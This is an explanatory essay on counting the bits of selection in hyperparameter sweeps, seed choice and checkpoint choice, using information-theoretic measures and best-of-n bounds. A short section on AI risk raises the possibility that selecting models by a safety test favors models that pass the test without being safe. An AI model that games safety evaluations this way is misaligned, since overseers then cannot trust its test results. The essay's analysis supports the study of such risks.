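# Counting the bits of selection in hyperparameter sweeps, seeds and checkpoint choice

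## What is counted when developers choose among trained models

Developers of machine-learning models usually train several versions, score them on a test and keep the one that scores best. This selects for whatever raises the test score, in addition to the training that shaped each version. Information theory measures the amount of selection in bits, which can be used to estimate how much the choice contributed to the model that people end up using.

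A team on a small language-model project may not know how large a step its training algorithm should take at each update, so it tries four values of this setting, called the learning rate. The model's initial weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the order of the data are random, and a single number, the seed, determines both. The team runs each learning rate with four seeds and saves eight checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at different points in training, from each of the sixteen runs. It then scores all 128 checkpoints on questions kept out of the training data and releases one.

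### The inner loop and the outer loop

Two processes produced the shipped model. The inner loop is the series of gradient updates within one run. For each batch of data, the algorithm computes which way every weight should move to reduce the error, then moves it a little. The outer loop is everything the developers do between or after runs to decide which model or recipe to keep. A recipe is the data, code, architecture and settings that define a run. Engineers call the settings hyperparameters, and they call a set of runs with different hyperparameters a sweep. In the outer loop, developers keep some sets of weights and discard others, or change the recipe and train again, but they don't adjust any weight directly.

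In many projects nobody writes down the outer loop. *Safin-1.5* (2026), which describes a round-by-round method for hardening a model against attacks, states its outer loop as a formula. Each round starts from the current model and the attacks that succeed against it. A search tries training recipes, each of which produces a checkpoint. A gate that stays the same in every round removes the recipes that fail a joint test of safety and general ability. The checkpoint from the passing recipe with the largest gain in safety becomes the model for the next round. If no recipe passes, the current model is kept and the process stops.

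A candidate is a model that somebody scored and could have kept. Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, part of a guide to tuning, advises engineers to spend most of their time on experiments that teach them about the problem and comparatively little on maximizing the validation score. A run that a team makes only to see what one setting does, and would never ship, is not a candidate, although its result may well influence the next recipe. The same guide warns against adopting changes that were in well-performing runs "merely through historical accident", a reminder that whoever keeps a model keeps all its properties, including those the selection criterion (the score or test used to compare candidates) did not cover.

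"Inner" and "outer" have a second use in writing about AI risk. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue about evolution and AI, one character calls natural selection, and by analogy gradient descent, the "outer optimization loop", with the resulting mind on the inside. Gradient updates are the outer process in this usage but the inner one in model selection.

### Halving, and a measure of optimization power

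Suppose the team ranks its 128 candidates by score and discards the worse half. That is one bit of selection, and 64 models remain. After seven halvings, one model is left. The log-count is the base-2 logarithm of the number of candidates compared in one choice, which here is 7. It grows slowly with the number of candidates, since eight bits require 256 candidates, ten require about a thousand, and twenty require about a million.

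The general form of the idea comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*. He starts from two things: an ordering of the possible outcomes from worse to better, and a probability measure over them that describes what would happen without any optimization. One then adds up the probability of all outcomes at least as good as the one obtained, and takes minus the base-2 logarithm of that share:

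optimization power = −log₂ (share of outcomes at least as good as the one obtained)

Suppose there are eight equally likely outcomes and the process reaches the second-best. Two of the eight, or one quarter, are at least that good, so the result is 2 bits of selection. The best outcome would give 3 bits, the fourth-best 1 bit, and the worst 0, since every outcome is at least as good as the worst.

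But the figure for a single outcome mixes selection with luck. Someone who picks one of the eight at random will sometimes get the best and score 3 bits, and the average over all eight ranks is about 1.09 bits even though no selection took place. The figure is informative about the process when it is well above what random choice tends to produce, or when we know how the choice was made.

### The number depends on a baseline and on a ranking

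Yudkowsky states that the number of bits is relative to the measure of unoptimized outcomes. For choices among trained models, the natural baseline is the base distribution, which is the distribution of models the process would yield if the developers took one candidate without looking at the scores. People can disagree about what that distribution is. For example, two of the team's four learning rates might be so high that every run using them ends in a useless model. Against all 128 candidates, the winner represents 7 bits. An experienced engineer would never have tried those two values because she already knew they would fail, so against her base distribution of 64 models the same winner represents 6 bits.

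Separating the outer loop of developers' choices from the inner loop of gradient updates requires a baseline of models that have already been trained. With a much wider baseline of models with random, untrained weights, almost none would match the winner, and nearly all of the enormous number of bits would be due to the gradient updates.

The score used to rank the models matters as much. Suppose eight finalists differ in coding ability and in how reliably they refuse dangerous requests, and the team ships the best coder. That choice counts as 3 bits of selection for coding. If the same model ranks sixth on refusals, the choice counts as about 0.42 bits on that score, less than a random pick would average. A statement that a project "applied seven bits" is therefore incomplete unless it also says which score the team used to rank the models.

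Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far selection moves a distribution from its base. *Fruit of Preterition*, an essay on the information theory of natural selection, describes it as the "extra bits from using the wrong code". For example, a clerk might record which model a team ships, using a code that gives the shortest average message if the team picks blindly. When the team selects instead, the KL divergence is the average number of extra bits this code uses per message, compared with a code designed for how the team actually chooses. Some authors state it in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms; one nat is about 1.44 bits.

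With eight equally likely models, the KL divergence is 3 bits if a team always picks the best, 2 bits if it picks at random from the best two, and zero if it picks at random from all eight, so luck no longer counts as selection. KL divergence doesn't depend on which model is favored, so a team that always shipped the worst one would also score 3 bits. Only the ranking shows what the selection favored. When the base is the wider population from which the team drew its candidates, the exact figure for best-of-*n* (drawing *n* models independently and keeping the highest-scoring) is also somewhat below the log-count.

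### Rival measures

Both measures ignore how much better one outcome is than another. Matt MacDermott and a co-author find this unsatisfying in *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023). They argue that reaching the second-best of three outcomes should count for more if it is nearly as good as the best than if it is barely better than the worst. They try out a fix that gives every outcome a numerical value, or utility, and replaces the share of probability in Yudkowsky's formula with a share of expected utility, counted upward from the worst outcome.

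The repair is brittle because adding an outcome with probability zero can change the result. If two equally likely outcomes are worth 0 and 1, all the utility above the worst comes from the better one, so reaching it counts as 0 bits, whereas Yudkowsky's formula gives 1. Adding an outcome worth −1,000 that never occurs raises the figure for the same achievement to almost exactly 1 bit. MacDermott describes this problem as losing credit for optimizing, though in this example the credit increases.

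The other alternative in *Towards Measures of Optimisation* comes from John Wentworth, who turns the utility function into a probability distribution in which an outcome's probability doubles with every extra unit of utility. Maximizing expected utility is then the same as bringing the distribution of results as close as possible to that target, as measured by cross-entropy, the average message length under a code built for the target. The weakness of this measure is that doubling the scale of the utilities doubles the bits, because the extra bits that one action achieves over another exactly equal its extra units of expected utility. The essay ends without an accepted measure.

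The older approach is enough for choosing among models, because a developer who keeps the top scorer uses only the order of the scores. However, bits measure rarity and leave out the size of the gain. *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the standard illustration of a bit count, in which a one-in-a-million solution counts as 19.9 bits. It then objects that a solution could be ten thousand bits harder to find and only slightly better. A commenter replies that this is a fact about the problem. If half of all solutions already score at least 0.99 on a scale that ends at 1, one bit of selection is enough to reach 0.99, and a hundred more bits can add at most 0.01.

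Readers of Yudkowsky's post also complained that his formula leaves out the number of trials. One of them later distinguished power, which an observer infers from the result, from effort, which depends on how the search works. The log-count is a measure of effort, since it starts from the number of models a team compared. It tracks the rarity of the result only if the scores are accurate and the candidates really differ from one another, and in practice neither condition holds completely.

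### Why anyone wants the count

Arguments about AI risk often depend on what an optimization process favors. Developers who choose among models by a safety test may favor safe models, but they may also favor models that pass without being safe. How much this matters depends partly on how strongly developers select, which writers disagree about.

Some treat repeated selection among models as a second strong optimizer. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, argues that developers reuse the data and designs of models that test well, so tests act as selection pressure across generations. In his simulation, each model is a collection of "beliefs", and each belief has a true value and a separate effect on the test score. Models with higher scores leave more copies. When score and value were uncorrelated, harmful beliefs that scored well made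 up about 35% of the final populations; when the correlation was perfect, they disappeared. The strength of selection mostly changed how fast a population settled. In the simplest version, the harmful share stayed between 19% and 21% across the settings tried. Eicher chose the link between score and value himself, so these numbers illustrate a mechanism and do not measure any real laboratory. They suggest that even mild selection can change a population substantially over many generations, and that the quality of the test may matter more than the strength of selection.

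Recent practice gives this side more evidence. In an August 2026 post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Chen, Wen and Kirchner have AI systems propose training methods and data to improve several safety benchmarks at once, which automates much of an outer loop that people used to run by hand. Spending can also make the outer loop look large. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, only about a tenth of it on the final training runs of released models.

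Others regard the outer loop as negligible compared with training. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Quintin Pope contrasts AI development with evolution, where he estimates that a human brain makes over a billion learning updates for each step of natural selection. He argues that AI developers avoid massive searches over architectures and hyperparameters because one large run is a better use of the same computing power, and that they tune on small models first. He cites OpenAI's report on GPT-4, which calls extensive tuning of a model that size infeasible and describes predicting some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power. Pope doubts that all the tuning for GPT-4 used as much computing power as the final run.

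Epoch's estimate does not refute him, since it covers a later year and includes synthetic data and basic research as well as experiments. In any case, the amount of computing is a poor measure of selection. A laboratory can spend a lot on one experiment that gives it no models to choose between. Choosing among eight checkpoints from a run it was already making provides up to three bits of selection and requires little more than storage and scoring.

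To quantify the disagreement, one first has to identify each choice the developers made and count the candidates in it. That count then has to be reduced, because scores are noisy and many candidates are nearly identical. Redesign of the recipe is treated separately, since a developer who learns from one run and changes the next does more than pick from a list. The total can then be compared with the information that gradient updates put into the weights. There is little point in asking what the bits could have changed in the model before making that comparison.

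## How many bits one choice among n candidates can exert

Suppose a team trains the same recipe 16 times, changing only the seed, and keeps the model with the highest test score. This is best-of-*n* with *n* = 16, the simplest case to analyze because every run is an independent draw from one training process. Three figures could correctly be called the amount of selection, but they measure different things. The log-count is 4 bits. The KL divergence between the distribution of models selected this way and the distribution of models from single runs is 2.65 bits. The winner's optimization power, by Yudkowsky's formula, averages 4.88 bits.

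### The log-count is a ceiling

The log-count is the length of the message needed to name the winner. Before anyone sees the scores, each of the 16 runs is equally likely to win, so identifying the winner takes four yes-or-no answers. In information theory, this number is the entropy of the choice. QuantEcon's lecture notes *Statistical Divergence Measures* give the maximum entropy for *n* options as log *n*, reached when all are equally likely.

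The log-count is also an upper limit on the KL divergence, where the base distribution is a random pick from the *n* candidates. The team can keep a given model only if it is among the candidates, and the chance of that is at most *n* times the chance that a random pick would yield it. Selection can therefore make no model more than *n* times as likely as a random pick would. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between these two probabilities, taken over the models the team keeps, so it cannot exceed log *n*.

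This argument holds even if the runs aren't independent, the scores are inaccurate and the choice is arbitrary. A committee that picks one of 16 models for any reason exerts at most 4 bits of selection.

A choice exerts the maximum number of bits when the candidates form a fixed list and the same one always wins. For example, the team that always picks the best of eight known models exerts 3 bits. When the candidates are fresh draws from a wide population, the KL divergence is lower by an amount we can calculate.

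### Deriving the KL divergence

Each model has a percentile *u*, the share of the base distribution that scores below it. We assume for now that no two models tie. A single run is then equally likely to land at any percentile between 0 and 1, so the density of *u* is 1 throughout that range.

1. The winner's percentile is at most *u* only if all *n* candidates are at or below *u*. For independent runs, the probability of this is *u*ⁿ.
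2. The density of the winner's percentile is the derivative, *n*·*u*ⁿ⁻¹. With 16 runs, a model at the very top is 16 times as likely to ship as it would be in a blind pick, and a model at the median is about 2,000 times less likely.
3. Because the base density is 1, the ratio of the two densities is also *n*·*u*ⁿ⁻¹. Its natural logarithm is ln *n* + (*n* − 1)·ln *u*.
4. The KL divergence is the average of that logarithm over winners. The average of ln *u* for the winner, which is the integral of *n*·*u*ⁿ⁻¹·ln *u* from 0 to 1, equals −1/*n*.

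The result is:

KL divergence = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n* nats

For 16 runs this is 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84 nats, or 2.65 bits. The same density gives the winner's average percentile, *n*/(*n* + 1), which is also the chance that the winner outscores one fresh run. For 16 runs that chance is about 94%.

The difference from the log-count, (*n* − 1)/*n* nats, is information about the losers. If run 7 of 16 wins, we learn that it is probably good and that the other fifteen scored below it. If the winner is at percentile *u*, each loser lies between 0 and *u*, and knowing this is worth −ln *u* nats. That averages 1/*n* nats for each of the *n* − 1 losers. The team discards those models, so this part of the log-count has no effect on what ships. It never exceeds 1 nat, or 1.44 bits.

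### How rare the winner is

The share of the base distribution at least as good as the winner is 1 − *u*, so Yudkowsky's formula gives −ln(1 − *u*) nats. For a single random run, this quantity has an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 nat. For the best of *n* runs, it is distributed as the largest of *n* independent draws from that distribution.

With *n* bulbs burning, the first failure comes after 1/*n* years on average. The next takes another 1/(*n* − 1) years, because one bulb fewer is at risk, and so on until the last bulb burns alone for one more year. The expected optimization power of the winner is the sum of these waiting times:

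1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n* nats

For 16 runs, the formula gives an average of 3.38 nats, or 4.88 bits, which is more than the log-count of 4 bits. The excess is luck, which the formula includes even when there is only one candidate. With *n* = 1, it gives an average of 1 nat, or 1.44 bits.

As *n* increases, the winner's expected optimization power settles at about 0.83 bits above the log-count, and the KL divergence at about 1.44 bits below it. For many purposes the differences among the three don't matter, and the log-count is the easiest to compute. When they do matter, the KL divergence is the right figure for how much the procedure changed the distribution of shipped models, and the expected optimization power is the right one for how unusual the shipped model is.

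| Candidates | Log-count (bits) | KL divergence, upper bound (bits) | Winner's expected optimization power (bits) | Expected best score (standard deviations above the mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.28 | 2.2 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 4.0 | 2.65 | 4.9 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 5.2 | 7.5 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 8.5 | 10.8 | 3.24 |
| 5,000 | 12.3 | 10.8 | 13.1 | 3.68 |

The first row shows how much the figures can differ for small *n*. A team that trains two models and keeps the better one needs a full bit to say which it kept. But selection raises the kept model's average percentile only from 50 to 67, and the KL divergence is just over a quarter of a bit.

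### How far the score rises

The last column gives the average gain, which bits don't measure, assuming that scores follow a normal distribution. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, on gwern.net, compares a dozen ways to calculate this average and tabulates exact values for up to 200 candidates. The integral used for those values also gives the ones for 1,000 and 5,000.

Each further bit of selection adds less to the expected best score. Going from one candidate to two raises it by 0.56 standard deviations, from two to four by 0.47, from four to eight by 0.39, and from eight to sixteen by 0.34. Going from 1,000 candidates to 5,000 requires 4,000 more training runs and raises it by 0.44.

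The expected best score among *n* candidates is at most √(2 ln *n*) standard deviations above the mean, and the gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of *n*. The bound is a poor estimate for small *n*. For 16 candidates it gives 2.35, well above the true value of 1.77. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) cites experiments on language models' answers that found a similar pattern, with the improvement in score growing with the square root of the KL divergence. It also cites a later proof that the improvement can't grow faster.

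The expected best score on a real test is the mean score plus the table's value times the standard deviation of the scores. If runs of one recipe average 70% with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, the best of 16 should score about 70.9%, and the best of 1,000 about 71.6%. When the scores are noisy, part of that rise is measurement error and will disappear on a fresh test.

### Ties and the upper bound

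Best-of-*n* selects among a language model's answers rather than among trained models. The model writes *n* answers to the same prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user receives the answer with the highest score. Papers on the subject plot the improvement in score against the KL divergence from the original model's answers. For several years, researchers treated ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n* as the exact value of that divergence.

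*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cites six papers, the earliest from 2020, that state the formula as an equality. It proves that the formula is only an upper bound and that the true value can be far lower.

Their simplest counterexample is a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, where 1 is the better output. Best-of-*n* returns 1 unless all *n* draws are 0, so with large *n* it almost always returns 1. Going from equal probabilities to always returning 1 takes exactly 1 bit, so selection can't exert more than 1 bit here, however many draws it uses. But the formula gives 2.65 bits for 16 draws and 5.2 bits for 100, and it keeps growing with *n*.

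The derivation above fails here because it assumed that no two candidates tie. All the draws of 1 share the upper half of the percentiles. Within that half, the density *n*·*u*ⁿ⁻¹ is higher at the 99th percentile than at the 60th, and the formula counts this difference as selection even though both percentiles correspond to the same output. In their proof, Beirami and colleagues calculate the resulting excess for every possible outcome and show that it is never negative.

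Two training runs almost never end with identical weights, but their scores often tie. If the team breaks ties at random, it has no preference among models with the same score, so they count as one outcome in this calculation. A pass/fail test therefore works like the coin example. If half of all runs pass, a team that trains 100 models and ships one that passes has exerted 1 bit of selection on that test, instead of the 5.2 bits in the table. Ties also reduce the number of bits, but by less, on a short exam where most models get one of a few scores.

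The formula exceeds the true value by at most 2*n*(*n* − 1) nats times the probability that two random draws give the same outcome. For 16 runs, the excess is guaranteed to be below 0.1 nats if fewer than one pair in 4,800 gives the same outcome. This bound is conservative. In numerical examples with *L* equally likely outcomes, Beirami and colleagues find that the formula is accurate while *n* is well below *L*, and that the true value levels off once *n* reaches about *L*. If the best outcome has base probability ε, then for *n* much larger than 1/ε the excess grows without limit, roughly as ln(*n*ε).

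They also propose an estimator that uses ε, here the base probability of the outcome that won:

(1 − ε)ⁿ · [ln *n* + (*n* − 1)·ln(1 − ε) − (*n* − 1)/*n*] + [1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ] · ln([1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ]/ε) nats

The expression (1 − ε)ⁿ is the probability that none of *n* draws produces an outcome of probability ε. The second half of the estimator treats that outcome as a single block, and the first half treats all other outcomes as if they had no ties. When ε is close to zero, the estimator reduces to the old formula.

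For example, suppose 4 of the team's 16 runs tie for the top score. With ε set to one quarter, the estimator gives 1.34 nats, or 1.93 bits, compared with 2.65 bits from the formula. The weak point is ε. We can compute the probability of an answer that a language model has written, but not the probability that a training process yields a given score. The share of runs that tied is a rough substitute, and with few runs it may be far from the true probability.

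The estimate never exceeds the old formula. Beirami and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that its average never falls below the true value. The conjecture held in tens of thousands of random numerical trials. The estimate can vary a great deal between uses when a rare, excellent outcome appears among the candidates only some of the time. They also tested the estimate on answers from Gemma 9B, a small language model from Google. For prompts that the model gives few different answers to, such as a request for the capital of France, the old formula was already too high at around 20 draws, and the new estimate was much closer to the true value.

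### Rules that are less strict than best-of-n

Developers don't always ship the top-scoring model. They may prefer one that is cheaper to run, or distrust a small lead on the test. Soft best-of-*n*, from *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, is one way to describe a choice that favors high scores without always taking the highest. It draws *n* candidates and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(β × score). At β = 0 every candidate is equally likely, and as β grows the rule approaches ordinary best-of-*n*.

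Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, analyze this rule for language models' answers. In the 2025 workshop version, Aminian and colleagues prove that if all scores lie between 0 and *R*, then

KL divergence ≤ ln( *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)·e^(−β*R*)] ) nats

At β = 0 the bound is zero, which is exact because a random pick exerts no selection. For very large β it approaches the log-count, ln *n*, which is looser than the bound from Beirami and colleagues by (*n* − 1)/*n*. Its advantage is that it also covers the values of β in between. Suppose a team chooses among 16 models, and a model with the highest possible score is about 7.4 times as likely to be chosen as one with the lowest (β*R* = 2). The choice then exerts at most 2.4 bits of selection.

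Favoring high-scoring candidates can also work better than always picking the top one. When Aminian and colleagues scored answers with a weak reward model, strict best-of-*n* gave worse results at large *n*, and the soft rule reduced the decline.

If a team shortlists the top *k* of *n* models and picks one of them for reasons unrelated to the score, no model becomes more than *n*/*k* times as likely as before, so the choice exerts at most log₂(*n*/*k*) bits. Picking at random from the top 4 of 16, for example, exerts at most 2 bits. As with best-of-*n*, the KL divergence from a wide population is somewhat below this bound. For large *n*, the gap is 1.44 bits when *k* = 1 and about 1 bit when *k* = 2, and it shrinks further as *k* grows.

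Many teams use a pass mark instead. They train models until one reaches a fixed score. If a share *p* of runs would pass, this rule removes every model below the mark and makes each of the others 1/*p* times as likely. The KL divergence is exactly log₂(1/*p*) bits, with no correction for ties. A mark that one run in 16 meets gives 4 bits of selection, while one that nine runs in ten meet gives 0.15 bits.

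When a team trains models until one meets a pass mark, the number trained can be a misleading measure of selection. Suppose each run has a one-in-16 chance of passing and the first run passes. The log-count is zero, but the rule still exerts 4 bits, because the team would have kept going if the run had failed. Beirami and colleagues show how to estimate the selection when the chance of passing, *p*, is unknown. If the first success comes on run *M*, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(*M* − 1) is an estimate in nats that is correct on average. A success on the fourth run gives 1.83 nats, or 2.6 bits, and a success on the first gives zero. A single estimate is very noisy, so the method is useful mainly for a team that applies the same rule many times.

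Training until a run clears a pass mark that one run in 16 meets takes 16 runs on average, the same number as best-of-16, but it exerts 4 bits of selection where best-of-16 exerts 2.65. The team stops early if it is lucky and trains extra runs if it isn't. The resulting model beats a fresh run 97% of the time, against 94% for best-of-16. At equal KL divergence, however, best-of-*n* does better. A pass mark that exerts 2.65 bits yields a model that beats a fresh run only 92% of the time. Beirami and colleagues draw the same distinction for answers, where best-of-*n* gives more improvement per unit of divergence and the pass mark gives more per unit of computing.

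### From sampled answers to trained models

The KL bound can apply to outcomes other than answers, such as trained models. The proof requires *n* independent draws from one distribution, a score that ranks them, and a rule that keeps the highest-scoring one. Beirami and colleagues also assume a finite number of possible outcomes, which holds for trained models because a computer stores each weight with a limited number of digits.

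Independence is the condition that matters in practice. Runs that differ only in their seeds meet it, as do runs whose hyperparameters an engineer draws at random from a fixed range, provided the base distribution includes that random draw. A grid of four chosen learning rates does not meet it, because the values were not drawn from a distribution. Checkpoints from a single run are not independent either, because each one is trained from the one before, and the same is true of runs whose settings depend on earlier results. In these cases the ceiling of log₂ *n* bits still applies relative to a random pick from the candidates, but the lower figure of ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n* nats may not apply.

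When the choice is among models rather than answers, the divergence between models and the divergence per answer are different quantities. Suppose a team has two models, one that always answers in French and one that always answers in English, and it ships the French one. This is 1 bit of selection. Someone who didn't know which model the team would ship learns that bit from the first answer. The next 999 answers add nothing, because a model that answers once in French always does, so the choice exerts a total of 1 bit over the thousand answers.

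Now suppose the team ships a single model that picks one of the two languages at random for every answer, together with a filter that discards English answers and asks again. Users again see a thousand answers in French, but this time each one took a separate choice worth 1 bit, so the total is 1,000 bits. When a paper reports that best-of-100 sampling has a KL divergence of up to 5.2 bits, that figure is per prompt, whereas choosing the best of 100 trained models gives at most 5.2 bits in total, for everything the model will do.

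We also can't find the number of bits by comparing two candidates' answers. A model that answers in French and one that answers in English never give the same answer, and the KL divergence between their answers is infinite, but choosing between them is still worth only 1 bit. A single bit can change behavior a great deal if the two candidates differ that much, but it can't adjust many separate features of the model independently.

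*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* studies a simplified version of this contrast. A sequence consists of *m* independent symbols, and its score is the average of the symbols' scores. One method draws each symbol *n* times and keeps the best draw, and the other draws the whole sequence *n* times and keeps the best sequence. Choosing among whole sequences becomes less effective as sequences get longer, because good and bad symbols average out within each one. With 100 symbols, normally distributed scores and *n* = 16, choosing symbol by symbol raises the average score by 1.77 standard deviations of a single symbol's score, while choosing among whole sequences raises it by 0.18. Choosing among trained models resembles choosing among whole sequences to the extent that the models' strengths on different tasks vary independently from run to run.

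## Listing the candidates and adding up successive choices

The main record of the many choices a team makes in a project is the run log, which lists every training run the team started, with its settings and results. The number of lines in the log is not the number of candidates. To estimate selection, one has to turn the log into a list of choices and note for each what the team kept, which score it used and how many alternatives it compared.

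### Which runs count

A run counts as a candidate if somebody scored the model and could have kept it. It also counts if its score decided a setting that the team kept, even if the team threw the model away. Runs don't count if they crashed because a machine failed, if nobody scored them, or if the team made them only to measure something such as memory use.

Sometimes the settings themselves ruin a run, for example when a high learning rate makes the error grow until the model is useless. Google's tuning guide calls such runs infeasible and advises changing the search range if there are many. The team rejects these runs because of their results, so they count as candidates if the base distribution includes such settings. An engineer who would never have tried those settings leaves the runs out, as in the earlier example of the two useless learning rates.

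Google sorts hyperparameters by their role in an experiment. Scientific hyperparameters are the ones whose effect the team wants to measure, nuisance hyperparameters are the ones the team has to tune to make the comparison fair, and fixed hyperparameters keep one value throughout. Suppose a team wants to know which of two optimizers (algorithms that turn gradients into weight changes) works better. The optimizer is the scientific hyperparameter, and the learning rate is a nuisance hyperparameter because each optimizer needs its own. The number of layers might be fixed. The team tries 16 learning rates with each optimizer and compares the best run from each set.

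All 32 runs count as candidates. Choosing the optimizer contributes up to 1 bit and choosing the learning rate for the winning optimizer up to 4, for a total of 5 bits, which equals log₂ 32. Tuning the losing optimizer adds no bits because the team discards the result. The number of layers also adds none here. If the team chose it through an earlier comparison, those bits count toward that earlier choice.

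Suppose the log has 50 lines: these 32 runs, 8 that tried different mixtures of training data with the winning optimizer and learning rate, 6 that crashed and 4 that measured speed. The team chose one of 32 candidates and then one of 8, so the total is at most 5 + 3 = 8 bits. Taking the base-2 logarithm of all 50 lines would understate this limit, giving only 5.6 bits.

Google suggests rerunning the best configuration several times before adopting it, to see how much the result varies with the seed. Repeats used only for this check add no bits of selection. But if the team runs the configuration five times and ships the best of the five models, it has made another choice, which can add as much as 2.3 bits.

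### Staged and pooled selection

Suppose a team trains 16 models and keeps the best. It then trains that model further on different data to make 8 variants, and keeps the best variant. This staged selection gives 4 + 3 = 7 bits from 24 trained models. Pooled selection, in which the team trains 24 separate models and compares them all at once, would have given a log-count of 4.6 bits.

The bits add because the factors multiply. Choosing among 16 models can make a given model at most 16 times as likely to be kept as a blind pick would, and choosing among 8 variants of that model can make a given variant at most 8 times as likely. Together, the two choices can make a particular model and variant up to 128 times as likely as they would be if the team trained one model and made one variant of it. To reach 7 bits in a single comparison, the team would have to train 128 models. Selecting in two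 stages also raises the KL divergence, which can reach 4.4 bits with independent draws and no ties, compared with 3.2 for the pool of 24.

The bits from successive choices add up only if the new candidates inherit what the first stage selected. If the first 16 models differed only in their seeds and the team then trained 8 new models from scratch with the same recipe, the first choice would add nothing and the total would be 3 bits. If the 16 models differed in learning rate and the 8 new models used the best one, both choices would count, for a total of 7 bits.

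Ranking the same 16 models again on the same scores adds no bits of selection. The first winner is certain to win again, so the second choice multiplies its chances by 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero. Splitting the comparison into rounds doesn't change the total either. Cutting 16 models to the best 4 and then keeping the best of those gives 2 + 2 bits, the same as picking the best of 16 directly. Using a different score in the second round can change which model wins, but the total is still at most 4 bits because the team is still choosing one model out of 16. If the team shortlists 4 models for coding ability and ships the safest of them, up to 2 bits of selection are for coding ability and up to 2 are for safety.

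More bits don't guarantee a higher score. If the scores of the first 16 models have a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, the best of them should be about 0.88 points above the mean. If the 8 variants scatter around that model's score with a standard deviation of only 0.05 points, choosing the best variant adds about 0.07, for a total of 0.95. The best of 24 separate models should be about 0.97 points above the mean, even though choosing it takes 2.4 fewer bits.

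Only the choices on the path to the shipped model belong in its total. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) describe in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* how the Allen Institute for AI built Olmo 3, a family of open language models. All versions of a given size share a base model, which branches into a reasoning model and a model for following instructions. Choices about the base model count toward the totals for both, but choices the team made only for the reasoning model don't count toward the instruction model's total.

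### Grids and random search

In a grid search, the team picks a few values of each setting and tries every combination. *Predictable Scale* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) used eight learning rates and eight batch sizes (the amount of text the model processes per update), for 64 combinations. Choosing the best one amounts to up to 6 bits of selection, 3 for each setting.

In a random search, the team draws each run's settings at random from a range. A random search of 64 runs has the same log-count as the 64-run grid, 6 bits, but covers the settings differently. If the batch size turns out to make no difference, the grid contains only eight candidates that really differ, one for each learning rate, and choosing among them is worth 3 bits. The random search still has 64 different learning rates, although many will be close together. While a team is still exploring, Google prefers quasi-random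 search, which spreads the points more evenly than chance would.

When the best result is near the edge of the search range, Google recommends searching again over a wider range, since better values may lie beyond the edge. Suppose a team follows a grid of 64 runs with 32 more at higher learning rates. All 96 runs are candidates for the same setting, so choosing among them provides up to 6.6 bits. Adding 6 bits for the first search and 5 for the second would be wrong, because the new runs replace the earlier winner's learning rate instead of building on it. The team also learned from the first search where to look next, which is a form of feedback and needs to be counted separately.

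### Searches that stop runs early

Training every configuration to the end before comparing them uses a lot of computing power. Successive halving starts many configurations, trains each for a short time, drops the worse half and gives the survivors more training. Jamieson and Talwalkar (2026), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, a talk about their 2016 paper of the same name, illustrate it with 16 configurations:

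1. All 16 train for one-sixteenth of a full run, and the best 8 continue.
2. These train for another two-sixteenths, and the best 4 continue.
3. The 4 train for another four-sixteenths, and the best 2 continue.
4. The last 2 train for another eight-sixteenths, and the better one wins.

Each round uses as much computing as one full run, so the whole search uses as much as training four configurations to the end. In the talk's illustration, the best of four full runs reaches 89% accuracy and successive halving reaches 93%. The log-count is 2 bits for the four full runs and 4 bits for successive halving, one from each halving.

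The stopped runs count as candidates because the team scored them and could have continued them. However, the four bits do not all come from selecting for the same thing. The first round favors configurations that learn quickly early on, and only the last round compares nearly finished models. Jamieson and Talwalkar point out that an early cut can remove the configuration that would have been best, while a late cut saves little computing. Successive halving is guaranteed to find the best configuration only if the budget is large enough for the early scores to separate good configurations from bad ones.

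Hyperband runs several successive-halving searches in parallel, some of which discard configurations sooner than others, so the team doesn't have to choose when to make the first cut. If three searches start with 16, 8 and 4 configurations and the team keeps the best result overall, it has chosen among 28 candidates, which is up to 4.8 bits of selection. Adding the log-counts of the three searches would give 9 bits, which is too many because the team keeps only one of the three winners.

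Jamieson and Talwalkar also compared random search with Bayesian optimization, which uses the results so far to predict which settings are worth trying next. Across 117 sets of hyperparameter results, Bayesian optimization beat random search on average, but random search at twice the speed beat Bayesian optimization. Doubling the number of candidates adds one bit to the log-count, and in these tests that bit improved results more than choosing the candidates by prediction did. The comparison is about ten years old and did not involve large language models.

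### Settings chosen on small models

As Pope noted, developers of large models first tune settings on small models and then transfer them to the large ones. In the talk, Jamieson repeats a description he was given, in which developers train several small language models, make the best ones bigger and train them on more data, then scale up the best of those. If each larger model starts from new random weights, only the settings carry over from one size to the next.

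Li and colleagues went further and fitted a formula. They ran grid searches on models of various sizes and with various amounts of data, noted the best learning rate and batch size for each, and fitted two equations:

learning rate = 1.79 × *N*^(−0.713) × *D*^0.307

batch size = 0.58 × *D*^0.571

Here *N* is the number of parameters (weights) outside the model's vocabulary table, and *D* is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. The team left out one combination as a test, a model with a billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. For this combination, the equations give a learning rate of about 0.0016 and a batch of about 1.1 million tokens. The team then trained 120 models of that size with different settings. The loss (prediction error) at the settings from the equations was within 0.1% of the lowest in the search.

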